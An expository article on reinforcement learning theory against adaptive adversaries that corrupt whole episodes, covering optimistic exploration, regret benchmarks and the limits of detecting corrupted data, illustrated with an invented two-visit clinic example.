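# Adaptive adversaries that corrupt whole episodes in reinforcement learning

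## Episodic reinforcement learning and corrupted episodes

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm called the learner improves its decisions by acting and observing the results. In the episodic form, the learner attempts the same task many times, starting afresh each time, and each attempt is called an episode. Most of the theory assumes that every episode takes place in the same unknown environment. In the threat model treated here, an adversary may replace that environment for the whole of some episodes, knowing what has happened so far and how the learner is about to behave. The learner sees the resulting states and rewards but is not told whether they came from the real environment. The aim of the theory is to determine how much reward the learner must lose.

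### The task without corruption

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of S states, a set of A actions and, for each state-action pair, a distribution over rewards and a distribution over next states. Both distributions depend only on the current state and action. An episodic MDP also has a distribution over starting states and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. Over K episodes, the learner takes T = KH steps.

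The rest of this section uses an invented example in which a clinic sees each patient twice, and an algorithm prescribes drug X or drug Y at each visit. Each patient is one episode and each visit is one step, so H = 2. The reward at the second visit is 1 if the patient goes on to recover and 0 if not, so the expected reward is the chance of recovery.

| State | Drug | Expected reward | What follows |
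|---|---|---|---|
| New (visit 1) | X | 0 | improving 0.8, worse 0.2 |
| New (visit 1) | Y | 0.1 (quick relief) | improving 0.2, worse 0.8 |
| Improving (visit 2) | X | 0.9 | episode ends |
| Improving (visit 2) | Y | 0.6 | episode ends |
| Worse (visit 2) | X | 0.3 | episode ends |
| Worse (visit 2) | Y | 0.5 | episode ends |

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state at each step. Three states and two drugs give eight such policies here. A randomised policy is a probability distribution over deterministic policies, and the learner draws one policy from it at the start of the episode.

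The value of a policy is its average total reward per episode, and the optimal policy has the highest value. Dynamic programming finds this policy by working backwards from the last visit. At the second visit, X is best for an improving patient (0.9) and Y for a worse one (0.5). Prescribing X at the first visit is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and prescribing Y is worth 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.68. The optimal policy starts with X, although Y gives a larger immediate reward. Dynamic programming solves any MDP whose rewards and transitions are known, as Foster and Rakhlin (2023) show in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*.

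The learner does not know the table. Regret measures what its ignorance costs: for each episode, take the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the policy the learner used, and add up the differences. A clinic that always starts with Y, and chooses well afterwards, loses 0.14 per patient, or 140 over a thousand patients. Regret that grows in proportion to K means that the learner never stops making the mistake. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly, typically like √K, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. (Once some episodes are corrupt, the choice of benchmark needs more care, and the next section takes it up.)

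### Exploring, averaging and optimism

The clinic observes what happened after the drug it prescribed, but never what would have happened after the other drug. This is called bandit feedback, after the multi-armed bandit, the special case of an MDP with one state and H = 1. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the examples of a news site that picks one headline to show a visitor and sees whether the visitor clicks, and a shop that picks a price and sees whether the customer buys. The options in a bandit are called arms.

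Under bandit feedback, a learner that always picks whatever has looked best so far can get stuck on a worse option forever. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two arms. The first always pays 1/2. The second is better, paying 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The learner tries each arm once and then always chooses the one with the higher average. With probability 1/4, the second arm pays nothing on its single trial. Its average is then 0, so the learner never returns to it and loses 1/4 on average in every later round. If the learner could see what both arms paid in each round, it would correct the error.

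So the learner has to try actions that look inferior. Trying them at random is enough in a bandit, though regret is somewhat higher, but it can take far too many episodes when each episode has many steps. A standard example is the "combination lock", a chain of H steps with a reward only at the end. At each state, one of two actions moves the learner along the chain and the other ends the attempt. Random choices reach the reward with probability 1/2^H, which for H = 20 is about once in a million episodes.

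What works is exploration directed by a record of what the learner has and has not yet tried. The record starts from averages. Write N(s,a) for the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s. Then

r̂(s,a) = (sum of the rewards seen on those visits) / N(s,a)

p̂(s′|s,a) = (number of those visits that led to s′) / N(s,a)

estimate the expected reward and the transition probabilities. If 50 new patients have received X and 38 of them came back improving, the estimate of that transition is 0.76, against a true 0.8. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, pool visits from all steps of the episode, because in their model the real environment does not change from one step to the next.

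An algorithm that plans on these averages alone would repeat the two-arm failure. Optimism repairs this by adding to each estimate a bonus that is large where the learner has little data. The standard algorithm, upper confidence bound value iteration or UCBVI, is due to Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Before each episode it runs the backward calculation on the estimates, from the last step to the first, with the bonus b included:

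Q̄_h(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + Σ_{s′} p̂(s′|s,a) · V̄_{h+1}(s′) + b(s,a)

V̄_h(s) = max_a Q̄_h(s,a), starting from V̄_{H+1} = 0

Here Q̄_h(s,a) is an optimistic estimate of the remaining reward if the learner takes action a in state s at step h and acts well afterwards. In each state, the learner takes the action with the highest Q̄. A simple form of the bonus is about H · √(ln(SAHT/δ) / N(s,a)), capped at H, where δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Below the cap, quadrupling the number of visits N(s,a) halves the bonus.

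The bonus is just large enough that, with high probability, Q̄ never falls below the true value of playing optimally from that point. The optimal policy's value is then at most the optimistic value of the policy the learner chose, so the loss in an episode cannot exceed the gap between the optimistic and true values of that policy. This gap is at most a sum of terms, one per step, that shrink like 1/√N along the states the policy visits. A large loss can therefore occur only where the learner has few visits, and each such episode adds visits there. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is less than 2√N, the total loss grows at most like the square root of the number of episodes. For UCBVI, Azar and colleagues prove regret of order √(HSAT), which is H√(SAK), up to logarithmic factors and once T is large enough. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

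The argument depends on the assumption that the N(s,a) visits are independent draws from the same distributions. Corruption violates this assumption, and an adversary can exploit the optimistic rule to harm the learner, as explained in a later section.

### What corrupting an episode means

The nominal MDP is the fixed, unknown environment that generates every uncorrupted episode. In a corrupted episode, the adversary may replace it with another MDP that has the same states, actions and horizon but arbitrary rewards, transitions and starting distribution. The learner runs its policy as usual and records the resulting trajectory. The corruption level C is the number of corrupted episodes.

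Corruption can be accidental, as when patients in the clinic do not follow their prescriptions, an example Lykouris and colleagues mention. Suppose that 10 of the 50 patients recorded under X in fact took Y. On average, 40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 34 of the 50 improve, so the estimate for X settles near 0.68 instead of 0.8. More patients in the same mix will not correct the error, because some of the records describe the wrong treatment. The "adversary" is a worst-case assumption, so a guarantee that holds against a hostile opponent also covers an accident of the same size.

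Click fraud, the case with real malice, has motivated the subject from the start. An advertising platform chooses an advertisement for each page view and earns money when the user clicks. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a bot that keeps making searches that trigger a particular advertisement and never clicks on it. The advertisement then looks unpopular, and the platform shows a competitor's more often. The paper's other examples are fake restaurant reviews and building work next door that makes a restaurant less pleasant for a while. In all these cases, most of the data still come from ordinary users with stable habits, without whom there would be no fixed environment to learn.

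Click fraud needs only false rewards, and each page view is a single decision. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a better example of a wholly corrupted episode, in which a chatbot talks to a hostile user. The state is the conversation so far and the action is the chatbot's reply, so throughout the conversation the user controls the transitions by choosing what comes next and the rewards by rating each reply. Conversations with other users are unaffected. It therefore makes sense to measure corruption by counting episodes, since each hostile user corrupts one whole conversation.

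### From corrupted bandits to corrupted transitions

The corruption model began with bandits. Before 2018 the theory had two main settings. In stochastic bandits, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, and a learner can exploit this to achieve regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In adversarial bandits, the rewards can be arbitrary. Algorithms for that setting are robust, but they gain nothing when the data are well behaved. Lykouris and colleagues proposed an intermediate setting, in which rewards come from fixed distributions and an adversary then alters some of them. They defined the total corruption C as the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any arm's reward. Their algorithm does not need to know C, and its regret grows linearly with C. They also proved that a learner with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted data cannot in general avoid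 this linear growth.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies a harder version of the corrupted bandit problem, in which the underlying rewards are adversarial even before they are corrupted.

Thodoris Lykouris, Max Simchowitz, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Wen Sun extended the idea to episodic reinforcement learning in 2019. In their model, the adversary may corrupt transitions as well as rewards, and C becomes the number of corrupted episodes. The final version of their paper, *Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in Mathematics of Operations Research in 2025. In it, they describe their result as the first sublinear regret guarantee under bandit feedback that tolerates any departure from independent and identically distributed transitions.

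In a bandit, a false reward spoils one observation of one arm, but a false transition also changes where the learner goes next, and so what it can learn from the rest of the episode. False transitions can distort a plan even when every recorded reward is genuine. Suppose that, of the first 20 new patients who receive X, the adversary sends 10 to the "worse" state. About 8 of the 20 come back improving, so the learner estimates the probability of improving at 0.4. The estimated value of starting with X drops to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, below the 0.68 for Y, even if every other estimate is exact. A learner that plans on averages alone then switches to Y and stops collecting the data that would correct the estimate.

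Worst-case guarantees are also weaker when the adversary can corrupt transitions as well as rewards. If an adversary controls every reward in a bandit, older algorithms still achieve regret of order √T, where T is the number of rounds. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, note that research on corrupted bandits has therefore mostly pursued the better, logarithmic rates. Much the same holds in an MDP if only the rewards are adversarial. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, say that learners can handle such rewards with almost no extra difficulty. But when transitions are adversarial in every episode, they report, earlier work had shown first that sublinear regret is computationally hard to achieve, and then that it is hard even with unlimited computing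 power.

*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a best achievable regret of order √((SA)^H K) for fully adversarial environments, when the benchmark includes policies that may use the whole history. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is below K only when K exceeds (SA)^H. For the clinic, with three states, two drugs and two visits, the threshold is 36 patients. With ten visits, it would be about 60 million. This difficulty motivates a model in which the adversary can corrupt an episode in any way, but can corrupt only some of the episodes.

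The remedies used in bandits also don't carry over unchanged. A common one is to choose evenly among the actions not yet ruled out, so that a few bad early results cannot dictate the choice. This does little harm in a bandit. Over H steps, however, the combination lock problem returns, because a learner that chooses evenly at every state rarely completes a good sequence of actions. Lykouris and colleagues proved that, even without corruption, such a learner's regret can grow linearly for as many as A^H episodes.

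## The order of moves, what each side knows, and how loss is scored

A guarantee against corrupted episodes depends on when the adversary chooses and what it has seen by then. Lykouris and colleagues specified both in their 2019 paper on episodic reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues later adopted the same order of moves. The guarantee also depends on the benchmark, the policy the learner is compared with. More than one benchmark is reasonable, and the choice changes which bounds a learner can achieve.

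### One episode, move by move

Before the first episode, the learner knows the states, the actions and the horizon H, but not the nominal MDP M. Episode k then goes as follows.

1. The learner commits to a randomised policy π_k.
2. The adversary sees π_k and the states, actions and rewards of all earlier episodes. It decides whether to corrupt episode k and, if so, picks the MDP M_k that replaces M. If it leaves the episode alone, M_k is simply M.
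3. The learner draws one deterministic policy from π_k.
4. The episode runs for H steps in M_k, with the learner following the policy it drew.
5. The learner records the trajectory, which consists of the states it visited, the actions it took and the rewards it received. Nobody tells it whether M_k was M.

Every policy in this protocol is Markovian, meaning that the action depends only on the current state and step. Lykouris and colleagues concede that this restricts the learner in principle. In a fixed MDP, however, some deterministic Markovian policy always attains the highest possible value.

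The learner draws one plan at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If it instead chose at random between two long plans at each step, it would nearly always combine steps from both, just as random choices rarely get through the combination lock.

Suppose the two-visit clinic is undecided between two plans, "X-first" and "Y-first", named for the treatment they give at the first visit. At the second visit, both give X to a patient who is improving and Y to one who is worse. In the nominal MDP, X-first is worth 0.82 and Y-first is worth 0.68. For the next patient, the clinic commits to X-first with probability 0.9 and Y-first with probability 0.1, a mixture worth 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.806.

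The adversary sees these probabilities and decides to corrupt the episode. In its M_k, every patient who starts on X gets worse and every patient who starts on Y improves, while all the rewards stay the same. The clinic then draws the X-first plan. The patient takes X, earns reward 0 and returns worse. The clinic prescribes Y, which still works half the time in M_k but fails this time. The clinic's whole record of the episode is "new, X, 0; worse, Y, 0".

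The clinic averages this record in with the others. If 38 of the first 50 patients on X had improved, its estimate of that transition drops from 0.76 to 38/51, or about 0.745. The adversary did not know which draw would come up, so it had designed M_k for both. If the draw had been Y-first, the same M_k would have produced an improving patient and made Y look better than it is.

### What the adversary can change, and when it has to decide

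The adversary chooses the rewards, transitions and starting distribution of M_k freely, and it can make them differ from step to step, which the nominal MDP does not. In a clinic with three visits, for example, it could make Y cure patients who are worse at the second visit and harm them at the third. It can also choose which episodes to corrupt. It may put all its corruption at the beginning, when standard algorithms do the exploring they later rely on, and Lykouris and colleagues describe the damage as irrevocable.

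Rewards, however, must stay between 0 and 1. This restricts the adversary little, since a reward outside the known range would reveal the corruption. For linear contextual bandits, in which rewards depend linearly on known features of the available actions, Wei and colleagues point out that the learner can move an extreme reward back into the expected range.

Other papers treat the starting state differently. Chen and colleagues start every episode in the same state, and note that adding an artificial first state reduces the general case to this one. Wei and colleagues let the environment choose any starting state in any episode without counting this as corruption, but the learner sees that state before picking a policy.

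The adversary must commit before the learner's draw and before any of the episode's random outcomes, so some of its effort is wasted. Suppose it wants to turn a patient who would have improved on X into one who gets worse. The clinic gives X with probability 0.9, and a patient on X would have improved with probability 0.8, so a corrupted episode has the intended effect with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In the other cases, the patient either receives Y or would have got worse on X anyway, but the corrupted episode still adds one to C.

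In the bandit protocol that Lykouris and colleagues proposed in 2018, the learner also commits first to a distribution over arms. The environment then draws a genuine reward for every arm, and the adversary sees these rewards before it decides which ones to alter. The learner draws its arm last. The adversary wastes less corruption under this protocol because it can leave alone any round in which the arm it wants to discredit already has a reward of zero.

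Hiding the draw protects the learner most on actions it rarely takes. In the clinic, only one patient in ten starts on Y, so an adversary that can't see the draw has to corrupt about ten episodes for each false record about Y, while one that sees it has to corrupt only one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* makes the general point that corruption aimed only at the rounds in which the learner draws a rare action has a larger effect, by a factor of one over that action's probability.

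The adversary also cannot revise its plan once the episode has begun. How much this limits the adversary depends on how much information the state contains. The chatbot's state is the whole conversation so far, so a hostile user's M_k can include a reply to every possible conversation, and the adversary loses nothing by choosing in advance. But at the clinic's second visit, the state is only "improving" or "worse". An MDP's rewards depend on the state, the action and the step, so under M_k, each action must have the same rewards for a worse patient who started on X as for one who started on Y.

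### Who knows what

| Item | Learner | Adversary, when it chooses M_k |
|---|---|---|
| States, actions and horizon H | Known | Known |
| Number of episodes K | Known | Known |
| Learner's algorithm | Known | Known (worst case) |
| Nominal MDP M | Hidden; the learner estimates it | Known (worst case) |
| Current randomised policy π_k | Known | Known |
| Current draw from π_k | Known once made | Hidden |
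| Past trajectories | Known | Known |
| Past draws and other private randomness | Known | Known only so far as past actions and policies reveal it |
| Which episodes are corrupt, and each M_k | Hidden, even afterwards | Known |
| Corruption level C | Hidden, even afterwards | Count so far; the total only after its last decision |

For the entries marked "worst case", we can assume that the adversary knows both the nominal MDP M and the algorithm, even though the protocol shows it only policies and trajectories. A theorem in this area covers every nominal MDP and every adversary, including adversaries designed by someone who knows both M and the algorithm, so this assumption loses no generality. The learner in the 2019 paper has to know K in advance because its algorithm uses T = KH to set its bonuses.

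Showing π_k to the adversary gives it new information only if the policy depends on something outside the observable history. Otherwise, an adversary that knows the algorithm can compute π_k itself. Wei and colleagues accordingly define their adversary as one that uses the history up to the previous round. The 2019 algorithm, however, also assigns each finished episode at random to one of several data sets, and its later policies depend on these assignments. The trajectories do not fully reveal the assignments, so an adversary that sees π_k can learn something about them that it could not have worked out from the history.

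*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) formally models an adversary that can know more than the learner. The learner receives one label for each trajectory, and the adversary flips some of the labels. The learner may use only its observable history to choose a policy. A larger "master history" also contains the true labels, the list of flips and the adversary's own random choices. The paper assumes that, given the learner's history and chosen policy, the randomness in the next episode's transitions is independent of the master history. The adversary may therefore know everything about the past, but it cannot foresee the outcomes of the next episode's random transitions.

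### Why C is unknown until the end

Let c_k be 1 if the adversary corrupts episode k and 0 otherwise, so that C = c_1 + … + c_K. An adaptive adversary chooses each c_k after seeing what has happened so far, which depends partly on chance. C is therefore a random variable, and its value is not fixed until the adversary has decided whether to corrupt episode K.

Suppose an adversary leaves the first episode alone and corrupts the second only if the first patient recovered. If the clinic uses the X-first plan, the first patient recovers with probability 0.82, so after two episodes C equals 1 with probability 0.82 and 0 with probability 0.18, even though the adversary's rule is fixed. The distribution of C also depends on the learner's policy. Under the Y-first plan, the first patient recovers with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, so the probability that C equals 1 falls to 0.58.

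Other papers fix a limit on corruption in advance. In the 2018 bandit model, C is a cap on total corruption that holds however the random events turn out. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, the learner is told an upper bound on the number of flipped labels. The 2019 model has no cap and gives the learner no bound. Under its theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret in a run is at most a certain function of C, the number of corrupted episodes in that run. This guarantee holds even if the learner never finds out C.

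Lykouris and colleagues also assume, for convenience, that C is at least 1. Several terms in their bound are multiplied by C and would vanish at C = 0, although a learner has regret even without corruption. The assumption still allows the uncorrupted problem, because the adversary can "corrupt" one episode by choosing an M_k identical to M.

### Two benchmarks and the CH term

Write V(M, π) for the value of policy π in the MDP M, and V* for the highest value that any policy attains in the nominal MDP. Lykouris and colleagues start from a demanding definition of regret:

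Per-episode regret = Σ_k [ max_π V(M_k, π) − V(M_k, π_k) ]

The benchmark is a competitor that learns M_k before each episode, whether or not M_k is corrupt, and picks the best policy for it. The competitor does not know in advance how the random rewards and transitions will turn out.

A second definition ignores what the adversary did and scores every policy in the nominal MDP:

Nominal regret = Σ_k [ V* − V(M, π_k) ]

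Both definitions use the expected value of the randomised policy, so an unlucky draw or patient does not count against the learner. Both totals are still random, because the policies π_k depend on past data.

The corrupted episode above adds 0.45 to per-episode regret but only 0.82 − 0.806 = 0.014 to nominal regret. In M_k, the X-first plan is worth 0.5 and the Y-first plan is worth 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, the most any policy can achieve there. The clinic's mixture is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55, which is 0.45 below that maximum.

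To get from one total to the other, take the episodes one at a time. If the adversary left episode k alone, M_k is M and the two terms are equal. If it corrupted the episode, the per-episode term is at most H, because every value lies between 0 and H, and the nominal term is at least 0. So in each corrupted episode the first term exceeds the second by at most H. There are C such episodes, which gives

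Per-episode regret ≤ nominal regret + CH

The same argument works if the two terms are swapped, so the totals never differ by more than CH. In the clinic, H = 2, so 50 corrupted episodes can make the totals differ by at most 100.

Lykouris and colleagues use this inequality to set the corrupted M_k aside. They add CH to the bound once and then need to bound only the nominal regret. A better proof could not remove the CH term, because per-episode regret is at least of order CH in the worst case. The hard part is showing that the learner's policies do well in the nominal environment, even though the learner chose them using only data from a mix of corrupted and uncorrupted episodes.

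Chen and colleagues define regret on the nominal MDP from the start, and describe this as the same definition as in the 2019 paper. The small difference between the two affects comparisons, because a reader has to add CH to turn their bound into one on per-episode regret. Wei and colleagues also compute regret from the uncorrupted rewards and transitions.

A clinic that uses the X-first plan for every patient has zero nominal regret, whatever the adversary does. A clinic can have zero per-episode regret only if it also switches to the best plan in each corrupted episode. The adversary moves second and does not announce its choice, so the clinic could do this only by luck. Per-episode regret therefore includes some losses that no learner could have prevented.

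### Real harm or false records

The choice of benchmark also depends on whether corruption changes the losses the learner suffers or only what it observes. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, draws this distinction for bandits and for prediction with expert advice, where a learner assigns weights to N experts in each round and then sees each expert's loss. If an adversary corrupts the experts' predictions themselves, the learner suffers the corrupted losses, so Ito recommends measuring regret on those. If the adversary corrupts only what the learner observes, regret should use the true losses. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) takes the second approach, with corruption affecting only the learner's feedback.

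The clinic could face either situation. A faulty batch of drug X harms actual patients, and a score based only on the nominal MDP would leave that harm out. A clerk who enters recoveries as failures harms patients only indirectly, when the clinic changes its prescriptions because of the false entries, and nominal regret measures that harm.

In Ito's setting, regret measured on the true losses and regret measured on the corrupted losses differ by at most 2C, where C is the total size of the changes to the losses. The choice between them changes the best achievable bound. Let Δ be the gap in average loss between the best expert and the next best, and let L = log N / Δ. The best possible regret is of order L + C on the true losses and of order L + √(CL) on the corrupted losses. With L = 100 and C = 10,000, these bounds are 10,100 and 1,100, ignoring constants.

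Regret is smaller when measured on the corrupted losses, because corruption that makes a bad expert look good also reduces the loss counted against a learner who follows that expert. In both cases, Ito's benchmark is a single expert for the whole run, which is less demanding than per-episode regret, where the comparator can change every episode.

### The best fixed policy in hindsight

The corresponding benchmark for MDPs is the single policy that would have earned the most over the episodes that actually took place. The 2018 bandit paper similarly compares the learner with the best single arm on the corrupted rewards. For episodic reinforcement learning, *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) compares the learner with the best fixed policy on the corrupted MDPs.

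The table below applies all three benchmarks to a clinic with 1,000 patients. In 50 episodes, the adversary uses the M_k from the example. In each row, the clinic keeps the same policy throughout.

| Clinic's policy | Total expected reward | Nominal regret | Regret against best fixed policy | Per-episode regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-first | 804 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| X-first 0.9, Y-first 0.1 | 793.2 | 14 | 10.8 | 35.8 |
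| Y-first | 696 | 140 | 108 | 133 |

The best fixed policy is X-first, which earns 950 × 0.82 + 50 × 0.5 = 804. The all-knowing competitor earns 950 × 0.82 + 50 × 1.0 = 829. Per-episode regret can never be smaller than regret against the best fixed policy, since a competitor that may switch policies between episodes can also use the same one throughout. Where nominal regret ranks depends on the clinic's policy. It is the smallest of the three for a clinic that always uses X-first (tied with regret against the best fixed policy), and the largest for one that always uses Y-first, because Y-first was actually the right choice in 50 episodes.

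The fixed-policy benchmark allows a much stronger guarantee when the adversary corrupts mainly rewards. Let C^P be the total change to the transition probabilities and C^L the total change to the rewards. Leaving out other factors, Jin and colleagues achieve regret of order √K + C^P, however large C^L is. Against the nominal optimum, they note, order √K + C^P + C^L is unavoidable. If an adversary rewrites the rewards in every episode but leaves the transitions unchanged, a bound that includes C^L grows in proportion to K and is vacuous, whereas theirs still grows like √K. The two kinds of regret differ by at most order C^P + C^L, so their bound implies the one that Wei and colleagues proved against the nominal optimum, but Wei and colleagues' bound does not imply theirs.

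When transitions vary, the fixed-policy benchmark, unlike the other two, depends on whether the all-knowing competitor may remember earlier steps. Memory gives no advantage in any one MDP, where a Markovian policy is enough, but it can help a single policy that has to serve many MDPs, because the first few steps of an episode may indicate which transitions are in force. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* therefore treats regret against Markovian policies and against history-dependent policies as separate problems.

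### If the learner had acted differently

Both benchmarks that use the corrupted MDPs have a further problem when the adversary adapts. The adversary picked M_k after seeing π_k, so it might have picked another MDP or left the episode alone if the clinic had committed to another policy. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that standard regret then loses much of its meaning, because it compares the learner with a competitor who takes different actions while the adversary keeps reacting to the learner's.

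Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that watches only the first action. If the learner starts with a certain arm y, every arm has a loss of 1 in all later rounds; otherwise, every arm has a loss of 0. A learner that starts with y loses almost T over T rounds, yet its standard regret is zero because all the arms have the same loss in each round. Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret* instead, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by playing one fixed action from the start, given how the adversary would have responded to that action. The same example proves that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary.

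Later work avoids this problem by limiting the adversary's memory. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the adversary's behaviour in each episode depends only on the learner's last m policies. If the learner repeats one policy for m episodes, the adversary's response stops changing, and the learner can measure the policy's return against that response.

Corrupted MDPs avoid this problem differently, because V* does not depend on the adversary. Suppose the adversary can corrupt at most B episodes, whatever the learner does. A clinic that used some fixed policy throughout would collect at most KV* + BH reward in expectation, since each corrupted episode can raise its total by at most H. The actual learner collects at least the nominal value of its policies minus BH. Subtracting the second bound from the first shows that policy regret is at most nominal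 regret + 2BH. This bound does not help against the adversary in the first-action example, because that adversary can change the losses in nearly every round.

The cap has to hold in the imagined run as well as the real one. Without a cap, an adversary could leave alone any clinic that experiments with both drugs and corrupt every episode of a clinic that always starts with X. The first clinic would then end with C = 0, but we could infer nothing from that figure about how it would have fared under the second clinic's policy.

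## Why the learner cannot tell which episodes were corrupted

Nobody tells the learner which episodes the adversary corrupted, but the learner could try to work this out from its records. Four features of the setting make this difficult. The learner has no clean model of the environment to compare an episode with, and it gets only one trajectory from each episode. An odd trajectory may be due to chance, and the adversary can keep every false value within the normal range. A learner can use exceptions to all four, but an example with two actions shows that the adversary still has a way to stay hidden.

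### No clean model to compare with

To recognise a false transition, the clinic would need to know the true probabilities, but it can only estimate them from the records that the adversary has been corrupting. Suppose 100 new patients have received X and the adversary sent 30 of them to the "worse" state. The share who improve is then about 0.56 instead of 0.8, a difference six times the 0.04 or so that chance alone would typically cause. The clinic cannot notice this distortion because it does not know that the share should be 0.8.

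The clinic may find out later if the adversary stops and the clinic keeps prescribing X, because the first 100 patients will eventually stand out from the rest. The nominal environment never changes, so a difference that large almost certainly comes from corruption, and a clinic that knows most episodes are clean can trust the larger group. But the adversary can prevent this comparison by spreading its corruption evenly over time, or by making X look so bad at the start that the clinic stops prescribing it.

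Lykouris and colleagues contrast bandit feedback with the "generative" setting, in which the learner can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. If the simulator runs the nominal MDP, it would solve the problem by giving the learner uncorrupted samples to compare with its episodes.

### One trajectory per episode

Even a clinic that knew the true probabilities could seldom tell whether a particular episode was corrupted. Suppose it treats 1,000 patients with the X-first plan, and in 50 of these episodes the adversary uses the M_k from the previous section, in which every patient who starts on X returns worse. The record "new, X, 0; worse, Y, 0" then comes from about 95 genuine episodes (950 × 0.2 × 0.5) and 25 corrupted ones (50 × 0.5). A clinic that knew M, M_k and the rate of corruption could conclude only that such a record has a 21% chance of being corrupted.

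Throwing out the suspicious records would make the clinic's estimates less accurate. Without those 120 patients, 760 of the remaining 880 improved after X, a share of 0.86. Keeping every record gives 0.76, which is closer to the true share of 0.8. Filtering also distorts the estimate for Y at the second visit. It removes every patient who was worse at that visit and for whom Y failed, so Y appears to work every time.

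Longer episodes give the learner more data for detecting corruption. Suppose an action normally yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the learner takes it 400 times in one episode. If it yields 1 in 70% of those tries, the average reward is eight standard errors above its normal value, and the learner can flag the episode without waiting for others like it. To stay hidden, the adversary has to make smaller changes or confine them to states that the learner rarely visits.

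Corrupting a whole episode can also create links between its steps that no single MDP would produce. Suppose the clinic starts every patient on Y. In one episode in ten, the adversary gives quick relief at the first visit (reward 1) and then makes the second treatment fail. Among patients who return worse and receive Y again, half of those without quick relief recover, but only about 24% of those with it do. In an MDP, the first reward cannot help predict recovery once we know the patient's state and drug at the second visit. The clinic could therefore detect the corruption and work out that about half of the records with quick relief are false.

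An adversary can avoid leaving this trace by altering only one state-action pair that the learner visits at most once per episode. If it also chooses which episodes to corrupt at random, the mixture of clean and corrupted episodes has exactly the same distribution as clean data from a slightly different MDP.

### False values in the normal range

The learner can sometimes detect crude corruption, because a reward far outside the normal range is very probably false. It can clip such a reward to the nearest edge of the range, as Wei and colleagues do for linear contextual bandits. Clipping limits the damage but does not restore the true reward. If a clinic records 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, a corrupted reward of 50 is clipped to 1 even if the patient did not recover.

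The limit on each value still matters because it also limits how far a given number of false records can move an average. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) gives the example of a survey of academic salaries, where true answers range from zero to a million dollars. If a tenth of the answers are false, the average can be wrong by about $100,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, the same share of false answers moves the average by at most 0.1. For data with a wide range, the paper recommends comparing medians, which a few extreme values barely affect.

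The range of the rewards also changes what an attacker has to do to control a learner. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that if rewards are unbounded, an attacker can steer any learner with the best possible regret rate towards a chosen policy by changing rewards alone. The total manipulation needed grows only like the square root of the length of training. With bounded rewards, an attacker who can also change the learner's actions achieves the same rate.

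Zhang and colleagues tested large and small corruptions on simulated robots. In 1% of episodes, their adversary reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. At a factor of 64, the standard algorithm TRPO failed completely. At a factor of 4 or less, it learned the hardest task, controlling a simulated humanoid, about as well as it did without an attack. Their own algorithm filters out suspicious data before each update, and it caught more of the false data as the factor grew. In these runs, the corruption that was hard to detect also did little harm, but the adversary was not trying to avoid detection. An adversary that chooses its false values carefully can do lasting harm while keeping them within the normal range.

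### Two worlds with the same data

A simpler clinic sees each patient once (H = 1) and chooses between drugs A and B. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Drug A works half the time. Drug B is slightly worse than A in world 1 and slightly better in world 2, and the clinic does not know which world it is in. The adversary corrupts each episode with probability 1/11. In a corrupted episode, the reward for B is always 1 in world 1 and always 0 in world 2, while the reward for A is unaffected.

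| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A pays 1 with probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B truly pays 1 with probability | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B's reward in a corrupted episode | 1 | 0 |
| B appears to pay 1 with probability | 10/11 × 0.45 + 1/11 = 0.5 | 10/11 × 0.55 = 0.5 |
| Better drug | A | B |

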